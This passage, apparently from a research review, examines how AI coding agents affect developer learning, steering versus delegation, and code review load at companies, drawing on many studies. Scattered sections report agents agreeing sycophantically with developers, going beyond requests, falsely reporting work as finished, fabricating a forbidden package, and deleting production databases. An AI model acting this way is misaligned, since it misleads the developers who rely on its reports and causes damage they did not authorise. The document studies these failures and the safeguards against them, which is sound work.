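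An AI tool can also help a person notice mistakes. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 computer science students who spent 45 minutes working on a small password manager. Six pairs worked without AI, and seven students worked alone with an early version of GitHub Copilot that suggested code as they typed. Most of the Copilot users forgot the command that saves changes to the database. Copilot often suggested it, and students then realised that their other functions needed it too.

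**Challenging the design.** Cursor's agent was poor at challenging a developer's design. It tended to agree with whatever the developer had said last, and one developer lost confidence in it because it would undo a change as soon as the developer called it wrong. Another developer asked open questions, such as whether a change could have negative consequences, and found unnecessary type checks in the existing code. An agent can therefore help question a design, but the developer may have to ask. This is a serious limitation because the most useful objections are often to things the developer never thought to question. Newer agents may object more readily, but these studies didn't test them.

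Welter and colleagues counted the episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge. Human pairs averaged 35 per session, and Copilot users averaged 18. But a pair has two learners, so if they shared the episodes equally, each had about 17.5, almost the same as a Copilot user.

The episodes differed more in content and outcome. With Copilot, 84% were about the code itself, while human pairs also talked about the task, the language and their tools. Copilot users were more than twice as likely as human pairs to trust an answer without fully understanding it. But human pairs lost track of the question in about one episode in eight, which hardly ever happened with Copilot. These results come from what students said aloud. One researcher did most of the labelling, and nobody tested what the students remembered.

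Developers also teach the agent things. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers succeeded on 64% of the issues where they gave the agent knowledge from their own experience of the project, and on 29% of the others. A human colleague would remember some of that knowledge a month later, but an agent may not have it in the next session unless someone writes it down where the agent will read it.

When two people pair, both should come away understanding the code, but when one partner is an agent, only one person can. If that person delegated everything, perhaps nobody understands it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes comprehension debt as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it must know to maintain it. Some teams skip a separate review for code written by a pair, since a second person has already followed every line. Code written by one developer and an agent shouldn't get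 the same exemption.

### How much people learn when AI writes the code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment by researchers at Anthropic. The experiment gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

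The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper and Anthropic's summary both give the gap as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason for the lower scores is that developers without AI worked through more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group.

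The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | Developers | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
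| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The developers who kept asking the AI to find and fix problems were the slowest and scored lowest, so frequent interaction doesn't help much if the AI does all the thinking. However, the groups were tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may simply have been better at learning.

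The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant instead of an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less involvement, but they didn't test this. No group worked with a human partner, so the results don't show that a colleague would have taught the developers more.

A later experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), did use an agent. In it, 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that made them write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent had better code at first but understood it less. When they had to extend it without the agent, they did about as well as the chatbot group, apparently because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding.

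Among the agent's users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. A correct pull request from a junior developer is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the author can explain the code or fix it later. Students understood the code better when the agent wrote it more simply, which is a good reason to ask for a simpler version before reviewing complicated code.

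### One task, steered and delegated

A developer can steer an agent, checking each step before the next begins, or delegate the whole task and review the result once. Steering is easier in an editor than on the command line.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let customers pause their monthly subscriptions, intending that customers keep the days they have already paid for. Someone who paid on 1 March and pauses on 11 March has 21 days left, so if they resume on 11 May, they should next pay on 1 June. The agent's plan instead lets the paid days run out during the pause and charges customers as soon as they resume.

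| Stage | Close steering | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | **The developer reads "charge on resuming" and corrects it** | The agent carries on without a check |
| Database | A weak clue: no field stores the days left | The agent adds the same fields |
| Calculation and tests | The developer tries the example and gets 11 May instead of 1 June | The agent's own test expects 11 May and passes |
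| Email to customers | The developer reads "We have charged your card today" | The email matches the code |
| Final review | The developer checks that the parts work together | **First chance to notice the misreading** |
| After release | Problems that every check missed | Customers complain about paying twice for 21 days |

A developer who steers the agent closely can correct the plan in one sentence. If the task is delegated, the misreading first appears in review, where the code, test and email all agree with each other. The developer who made the request may still notice it, but a colleague who sees only the diff probably won't. Another study by Tang and colleagues, of 11,579 editor sessions, found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and tend to refine it as they go, so such gaps in requests are probably common.

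A developer who steers an agent closely still needs to do a final review. Each step can look right even if the finished feature fails for a customer who pauses twice in the same month. A developer who has approved five steps in a row may also read the sixth less carefully.

A developer can take a middle course by checking the agent's plan and delegating the rest. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Pausing for ambiguity only works if the agent recognises it. In the subscription example, the agent went ahead as if the request had only one meaning, so this kind of pause would not have helped, though a fixed stop after the plan would have.

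### Whether steering gives better results

Kumar and colleagues' study gives the strongest support for steering. Developers who split an issue into parts and gave them to the agent one at a time succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. The developers who split issues also wrote more prompts, an average of 11 per issue compared with 7.

The developers chose their own approach, though, and those who worked step by step also read the existing code more often (on 83% of issues, compared with 60%). Their knowledge of the code may have mattered more than how they steered the agent. "Success" meant that the developer was satisfied enough to submit the change, sometimes after further tests or configuration. Nobody tracked the code afterward to see whether it had bugs.

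*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, seems to have found the opposite. Twenty students worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, used as an assistant that needed constant direction, and for 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that could work alone. They solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of the student's own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working, its solutions took 27.9 minutes, so delegating freed up the students' time but didn't produce a finished solution any sooner.

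The two studies don't really conflict, because Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using one agent, while Chen and colleagues compared an agent with Copilot. Only the agent could run commands and set up the project by itself, so its advantage may have come from those abilities rather than the lack of supervision. Existing agents had also failed to solve these tasks alone, so the students must have contributed something. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and one was surprised to get ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

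*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, one that answers questions and one that works as an agent. The agent cut average completion time by 61.7% and reported workload by 57.4%. Correctness did not improve significantly, but there was no clear loss of quality, at least on the tasks tested. Users also shifted from active collaboration to passive supervision.

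### The cost of steering and the missing evidence

None of these studies measured the burden of steering by randomly assigning people to steer an agent or delegate to the same one. In an early 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, described in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), using Cursor interactively took developers 19% longer than working without AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. This result is weak evidence of the burden of steering, though it is sometimes cited as such, because the experiment didn't compare steering with delegating and the agent was much less capable than today's. The experiment is more useful as a warning against relying on developers' own impressions of how much time they save.

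Whether steering saves time depends on how often an agent misreads a request and how long the repair takes. Suppose the extra checks take 20 minutes and prevent every misreading, while a misreading found at the final review takes the developer 60 minutes to repair. Steering then saves time only if the agent misreads more than one request in three (20 ÷ 60). If a faster agent reduces the repair to 30 minutes, the threshold rises to two in three. Steering is therefore less likely to save time as agents get faster. The better argument for it is that it may catch misreadings that the final review would miss.

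That argument remains unproven, because there is no good evidence yet on whether close steering reduces the number of defects that reach users. The lower rate of security vulnerabilities in jointly written SWE-chat code is only weak evidence, since developers chose how much to delegate.

Experiments with 20 or 50 people are far too small to show whether steering an agent reduces later fixes. In the AIDev pull requests, about 3.7% of agent merges led to a verified fix within 30 days. If steering reduced that to 2.5%, a study would need roughly 3,300 merged changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could run such a study by randomly choosing the tasks on which developers must steer the agent, then counting fixes over the following months.

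## Field studies and surveys of review at higher volume

Coding agents affect the colleagues of the developers who use them, as well as the developers themselves, because every change the agents help write joins a shared review queue. Companies have good records of this queue because their systems log each pull request, comment and approval. But the records are hard to interpret because other things usually change at a company while it adopts agents.

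### Separating the effect of agents from other changes

Suppose reviewers in some projects comment on 50% of pull requests before the developers start using agents, and on 35% a year later. It would be tempting to blame agents for the whole drop. But reviewers in projects without agents may have started commenting less over the same year too. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other. All the figures in this example are invented:

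| Share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted agents | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| Projects without agents | 48% | 38% | −10 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −5 points |

Agents would then account for only five of the 15 points. The two groups can start at different levels, but they must be groups that would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted agents. This assumption is called parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before adoption. When people adopt at different times, the design is called staggered, and researchers align each adopter's records by the date that adopter started.

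### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so conditions were close to a best case for AI.

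Each active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The engineers took ten months to reach the higher rate. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so they hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, based on a staggered comparison of each developer with colleagues in the same months. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, so either better models or something unrelated could explain it.

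The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the increase and 68% at the end. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

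Those percentages make it look as if people were doing less reviewing, but the total had tripled. Applying them to the growth in volume gives roughly these numbers:

| For every 100 pull requests before the order | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

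People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. These counts don't directly measure how careful reviewers were, since a reviewer can read closely and approve without commenting, or leave a trivial comment.

Careful review also stayed slow. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more changes skipped human review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

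The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But if the share stays about the same while volume triples, the company has to undo nearly three times as many changes. The researchers also found that bug-fix pull requests grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times versus 1.8 times per developer, at April 2026 levels of AI use). Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones, and the researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell which. A moderate rise in bugs, like the one the follow-up fixes in AIDev suggest, could easily have happened here without affecting the revert rate.

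This study's causal estimate covers only output. AI reviewers arrived for everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group and the study only describes how review changed. The extra volume probably contributed to those changes, since the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied a much wider range of companies, all customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The paper's August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events up to March 2026, including code submissions, calendar meetings and tasks in the issue tracker Jira. They counted work as finished when a Jira task was resolved, which happens once the code is in use.

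They compared firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted late or not at all. They argue that parallel trends are plausible because the security checks, legal approval and trials needed to buy such a tool take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. That seems reasonable, though a well-run firm might finish these steps sooner and also improve in other ways.

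Press coverage, such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), mostly describes the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper. They revised it on 14 November, using data from 655 firms up to August 2026. The new figures below come from Woodruff's blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
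|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% (to merging) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished Jira tasks | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but their new estimate, shown in the last row, is slightly above that limit. The popular summary that agents bring more code but no more software is therefore out of date. Finished work seems to have risen about a third as much as the amount of code. The five extra months of data, which cover newer agents, may account for the difference between the two estimates, but the set of firms also changed.

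Counting tasks would understate progress if the tasks had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar drop-off in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers. AI tools, including autonomous agents, increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Slow review can't be the whole explanation, since many GitHub projects have no second developer to review the code.

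### More drafts or worse drafts

Reviews could take longer because reviewers have more changes to read, or because each change needs more repair. Adding reviewers would shorten the queue but wouldn't improve the quality of the changes.

Volume alone could explain the longer waits, even though it rose much less than the review time did. At the firms in the August version, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of workers who reviewed code by 14%, so each reviewer had about 8% more to review (1.23 ÷ 1.14) if the workforce stayed the same size. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to completion is:

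time = time one review takes ÷ (1 − share of the time reviewers are busy)

Suppose reviewers used to be busy 80% of the time they set aside for reviewing. A one-hour review would then be finished, on average, five hours after submission (1 ÷ 0.2). With 8% more work, reviewers are busy about 86.3% of the time, and the average rises to 7.3 hours (1 ÷ 0.137). That 46% increase is close to the measured 49% and assumes no decline in quality. The 80% is invented, and a different starting point would give a different result, but queues lengthen quickly when people are already busy.

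Reviewers sent more changes back, which higher volume can't easily explain. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that the share of pull requests with requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%. The pull requests hadn't become significantly larger. A reviewer with too much to read would be more likely to let small faults through than to ask for extra corrections. In the November figures, reviews also took 58.5% longer once started, although that may include time spent waiting for the author to respond.

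Worse drafts are the obvious explanation for longer reviews and more requested changes, but reviewers may also have become stricter. In an interview with Chen and Stratton, a junior engineer said their employer had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's code about once a week. This rule lengthens reviews and probably increases the number of requested changes, even if the code is no worse. It is one case from 21 interviews, so we don't know how common such rules are.

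By March 2026, AI reviewers wrote 23.3% of all review comments at these firms, according to Slashdot. If the 35% rise in comments per pull request includes theirs, people may be writing only about 4% more than before (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04).

The results from the company with the doubling target only partly support the idea that the drafts are worse. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers seem to have spent longer deciding about AI-written changes without sending them back more often. However, the label isn't random, and developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to review.

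I think a longer queue best explains the delay in the firm-level figures, and either worse drafts or stricter rules best explain the requested changes. The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, which is consistent with reviewers catching many of the extra faults. But Jira bug reports are a rough measure, and the data don't include outages.

### Whether agents make reviewers careless

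People who rely on an automated system sometimes stop checking it properly, which psychologists call automation complacency. Awan (2026) looked for this in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, presented at ESEM, an empirical software engineering conference. The study followed 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after agents came into use there.

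After agents arrived, the developers reviewed faster, went into less detail and approved more readily, but so did a comparison group of 228 developers from repositories without agent activity over the same period. Awan concluded that the changes reflect a wider trend in software development.

This undermines any claim that rests only on reviews becoming quicker and more lenient after a team adopts agents. It doesn't show that agents have no effect on reviewers, because the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace, as many developers do. In the invented example, comments fell by ten points in the projects "without agents". If hidden AI use had caused five of those points, the underlying trend would be only five points, and the true effect of AI would be ten points instead of five. AIDev also ends in August 2025, before agents wrote most of the code at companies like the one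 with the doubling target.

The only large effect Awan attributed to agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing also improved somewhat on all three measures. Awan interprets these changes as developers putting more effort into documentation and tests, but agents may have written much of both.

Carelessness and overload can also have the same effect on the percentage of reviews with comments. At the company with the doubling target, the median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month both before and after volume rose, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Someone who had stopped caring would probably have commented less. It seems more likely that reviewers kept doing as much detailed reviewing as they had time for and approved the rest.

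### How doubled output uses up reading time

Even conscientious reviewers can quickly run out of time when the volume of changes rises. A hypothetical team of six developers spends 30 hours a week on review, five hours each. They receive 60 changes a week of 100 lines each, so they can read at 200 lines an hour, a speed at which individual reviewers have found more than half of defects. Then the team starts using agents and submits twice as many changes. In the last column, each change is also 70% longer, close to the growth in the median pull request that He and colleagues measured.

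| | Before | Twice as many changes | Twice as many, and longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Lines per change | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| Minutes available per change | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Speed needed to read everything (lines an hour) | 200 | 400 | 680 |
| Hours needed at 200 lines an hour | 30 | 60 | 102 |
| Changes the team can read at 200 lines an hour | 60 | 60 | 35 |

Doubling the number of changes halves the minutes available for each, and the growth in length reduces the time per line by nearly as much again. Reviewers would have to read 680 lines an hour, well above the Cisco study's recommended maximum of 500. If they keep to 200 lines an hour, they can read 35 of the 120 changes, or 29%. A manager who looks only at the number of pull requests would underestimate the problem, because that number is the same in the last two columns.

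With 50% more reviewers, the team would have 45 hours, still less than half of the 102 it needs. Those reviewers may also be hard to find. In Chen and Stratton's revised data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new colleague can't know it in the first week. The table also counts only one reading of each change. If reviewers send back 25% of changes instead of 13%, and reread each in full, the work grows by another 11% (1.25 ÷ 1.13).

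Companies short of reviewer hours will face pressure to loosen review. Woodruff describes a simulation from the revised paper in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. Five-year projections depend heavily on the model behind them, but the gap gives executives a strong reason to demand faster approvals. Time to approval falls whether reviewers understand changes more quickly or just read less before approving them, so a company can't tell from that figure alone which has happened.

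### What developers report

Surveys record what people have noticed, so they are useful for studying things that systems don't log, such as frustration. Much of the available polling comes from companies that sell tools for the problem they ask about.

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, surveyed 1,528 professionals who build, secure or run software. According to IT Brew, 85% said that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. That fits the longer review times measured at the Jellyfish firms, although a survey can't show how much longer reviews took or why.

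Developers' reports of saved time have fallen while measured output has risen. Atlassian, the company behind Jira, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Over much the same period, pull requests per developer rose steeply at the company with the doubling target.

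Both can be true, because developers may write code faster and spend the saved hours reviewing and correcting it, or fill them with more work. They may also have got used to the tools and forgotten how long tasks once took. People are poor judges of how much time the tools save. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A fall in reported savings is therefore better evidence that developers are disappointed than that they are producing less.

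Engineering leaders in the Atlassian survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. This suggests that some of this work falls to senior people, which matches Chen and Stratton's interview with the junior engineer who had to wait for a senior colleague. But leaders may partly be correcting their own agents' output. When managers at the company with the doubling target started using AI, their pull requests rose by about 86%, the largest proportional increase of any group there.

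About 80% of the Jellyfish firms had some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI reviewers appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. The company with the doubling target was far from typical, with AI reviewers on 84% of its pull requests. A survey that asked only whether a company uses AI review would be easy to misread as showing how much the company relies on it.

Opinions that developers publish unprompted are even harder to generalise from. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on articles and social media posts to build a theory of how AI changes review. Its sources range from a LinkedIn post announcing that Claude Code has solved the review bottleneck to an article arguing that changes written partly by AI and partly by people are the hardest to review. Such a collection can suggest explanations to test, but it can't show how many developers hold each view, because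 people with strong feelings or something to sell post more.

In the revised paper, reviews had become slower and drew more comments. After reading it, Woodruff withdrew an earlier claim, based on personal experience and vendors' studies, that most teams end up rubber-stamping changes. Human review did become thinner at the company with the doubling target, where total volume tripled and AI could approve some changes. The typical Jellyfish firm had only about a third more pull requests after adopting agents, so its reviewers may not yet have faced the same pressure.

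## Changes to review practice and the evidence for them

Teams that can't read every code change closely are changing what they ask of developers, agents and reviewers. The evidence for these new practices varies a lot. In the table, "trial" means that an experiment measured results with the practice in place, and "analogy" means that something similar worked for human developers or in computer security.

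| Change | Failure it answers | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A specification or examples before code | Misread requests and overreach | Trials, mostly small or indirect |
| Proof of what ran | False completion reports | Analogy |
| Limits on change size | Overloaded reviewers | Analogy |
| Review depth set by risk | Overloaded reviewers | Opinion |
| Permission limits and backups | Damage outside the diff | Analogy and incidents |
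| Disclosure of AI use | Reviewers who don't know how the author made the change | Opinion |
| A named person who can explain the change | Code that nobody understands | Analogy |
| AI review first, with a record of its misses | Bugs that hurried reviewers overlook | Trials for the review, analogy for the record |

### Agreeing on the task before the code

When an agent misreads a request, its code, tests and description may be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent write down what the code must do before the agent writes it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a version in which the developer must approve each document before the agent can start the next stage.

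*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) shows what such a document might contain for a refund feature. One rule is that a refund happens exactly once, however many times the same request arrives. A developer can test this by sending the request twice and checking that the accounts contain exactly one entry for it. Another rule forbids changes to the module that keeps the accounts, and an automated check of which files the agent edited can enforce it.

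*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives this approach some support. In its controlled experiment, developers who wrote out requirements before coding produced much more correct code in the first phase. They also spent time planning, so the written specification may not explain all of the improvement. Participants worked on small tasks with an older version of ChatGPT, not with an agent.

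*CodeSpec* (2026) tested an agent set-up that uses executable specifications. On the Lite version of the FeatureBench benchmark, it passed 70.7% of the tests, while four other set-ups with the same model passed between 59.8% and 65.3%. Its lead over the runner-up was smaller on the full benchmark (49.9% against 46.1%). On a third version, it completed 17 whole tasks and Mini-SWE-Agent completed 24.

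Even a short statement of scope in the prompt can help keep an agent from doing more than it was asked. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a list of what was allowed and what was out of scope. Without the list, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs.

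However, agents often write the specification too. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, agents had committed every specification in six projects. Across all the projects, 14% of specifications were committed together with the code they described, so it is doubtful that anyone had approved them first. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were empty placeholders.

Having the agent write the tests doesn't solve this. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found that agents struggle to write strong tests from a specification, and the tests' mutation scores stayed low even after the researchers fixed gaps and contradictions in the specifications. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents for a reusable library of interface components but ran its 222 tests on a demonstration app that used the library. It concluded that agents deliver what is checked, which may not be what was requested.

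A person therefore still has to read the specification and work out a few examples by hand, some of which the agent never sees. This takes much less time than writing the whole specification. Teams can also stop the agent from changing approved tests, as *Introducing Consort* (2026) proposes, though the planned experiment to measure whether this improves the code has not yet been run.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that reviewing the specification should replace reviewing the code as the main quality check, partly because the next model may regenerate the code. This is an opinion, and the SpecBench results count against it, because agents given detailed specifications still built features that failed when combined.

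### Proof of what ran

Some projects now ask for proof of testing instead of relying on the agent's summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that in a set of 1,750 agent runs, one model submitted finished work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of its tasks.

The Linux kernel's rules for AI tools, *AI Coding Assistants*, set out a procedure for assistants that look for bugs. For anything non-trivial, the assistant must try to create a reproducer, which triggers the bug on demand, and stop if the bug isn't real. It must then write a fix, build it, and check it with the reproducer or by repeating the whole analysis. It must disclose any of these steps it couldn't complete, because maintainers were wasting time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A person must review the result, and the assistant may never send anything itself.

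LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, also treats proof as a sign that a contribution is valuable. One good example in its AI policy is a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's behaviour.

In a company, proof usually comes from the build server, which can run the tests on a clean copy of the exact commit and attach the output to the pull request. The agent must not be able to edit that output. Jarmak recommends tying each result to the version of the code, the version of the checker and the environment, so that nobody mistakes an old pass for a new one.

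The argument for requiring proof is an analogy with human practice, where Fagan's moderator checked every repair instead of accepting the author's word. A genuine test record can still prove very little, so reviewers should check how many tests ran, what the result was on the old code, and which parts of the real program ran. This takes a few minutes, and most of the work is automated.

### Smaller changes, and closer review where more is at stake

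LLVM tells new contributors to start with small changes that they fully understand. It expects every change to be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. If a change falls short, a maintainer can ask the contributor to make it smaller, simpler or more useful. If the change is not making progress, maintainers can label it "extractive" so that other reviewers know to spend their time elsewhere.

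The case for small changes comes from studies of human code, and it is weaker when agents write the code. An agent can split a 2,000-line change into ten pieces in seconds, but a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour still needs ten hours to read them all. Splitting is worthwhile because the team can merge the safe pieces and send the difficult ones to the right people. Reviewers also raised fewer false alarms in the experiment with separated pull requests. But limiting the size of each change doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review, so a busy team also has to decide what to read closely.

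Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests deciding how closely to review a change based on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A payment system would then get a much closer review than a weekend prototype. This is one practitioner's opinion, but having no such rule may be worse, because a team that sets review depth by risk at least chooses which changes go unread. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, a vendor, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI, although nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

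In March 2026, Amazon's retail division introduced temporary safety practices for about 335 of its most important systems, according to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*. The change followed four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, described the practices as "controlled friction".

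*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal Amazon document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting about the incidents. The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of the incidents.

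If Amazon is right, a rule about AI-written code would have missed that incident, because the harm came from advice rather than code. Extra checks on important systems could have caught it regardless of who or what wrote the change, and they don't depend on engineers admitting that they used AI.

A risk label can be wrong, since a one-line change to an obscure settings file can look low-risk and still bring down a website. Basing the label on the files and systems a change touches is safer than basing it on the agent's description. A team can also fully review a random sample of low-risk changes to see what problems it is missing.

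### Limits on what an agent can do

None of these checks would have saved the databases at DataTalks.Club or PocketOS, because the agents deleted data without changing any code. Jarmak discusses a similar incident, in which the agent could reach both the database and its recovery data. A warning in the prompt doesn't remove that access. The remedy is to keep recovery data where the agent's credentials don't work.

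An agent might be able to read the live system but write only to a test copy. Before it did anything it couldn't undo, such as deleting a database, a person would read a preview of the command and approve or refuse it. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time. The approval step also has to prevent the agent from running a command that the reviewer rejects.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added a rule of this kind after an outage of its Cost Explorer service, requiring peer review for access to production systems. It denied that an AI agent had caused the outage. The Stack pointed out that AWS hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

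The case for these limits rests on incidents and on an analogy with ordinary security practice, which gives each user only the access they need. Experiments with written rules also suggest that instructions alone aren't enough. The statement of scope worked perfectly in the pilot with harmless tasks, but in Matter's experiment an agent often fabricated a package despite an explicit ban.

Approval steps slow the work down, and people who see too many stop reading them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, two of which could destroy data. Someone who has to approve all 200 will soon approve them without reading, but they can check just those two carefully. Backups need no approval, though a team should practise restoring them before relying on them.

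### Disclosure of AI authorship

Most open-source projects with an AI policy accept AI-written code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 policies among 2,000 popular GitHub repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of those policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI for code and 14.9% forbade it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found 118 policies in 1,000 popular repositories. Of those policies, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required a human in the loop.

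Few commits disclose AI use, but the share is rising. A count in August 2026 covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on software packages. Of their 589,798 commits in the year to 29 July, 2.93% carried an explicit AI marker, such as a credit line naming the tool. The monthly share grew from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

These figures are a minimum for AI use, and they partly reflect how one product marks commits. Most of the increase in February and March came from Claude Code's credit line, which appeared on 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March. Ten repositories also accounted for 40.8% of the marked commits.

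The Linux kernel project used to require contributors to disclose AI use with an `Assisted-by` tag naming the model, but it no longer asks for the tag. In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "LLM" (large language model), arguing that the model names advertised commercial products and added little useful information. By October, only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming version had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately left the tag out.

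Patchy disclosure of AI use can mislead reviewers who treat an unlabelled change as human work. For example, if AI helped with half of a project's commits but only 10% were tagged as AI-assisted, 44% of the untagged commits would involve AI ((50 − 10) ÷ 90).

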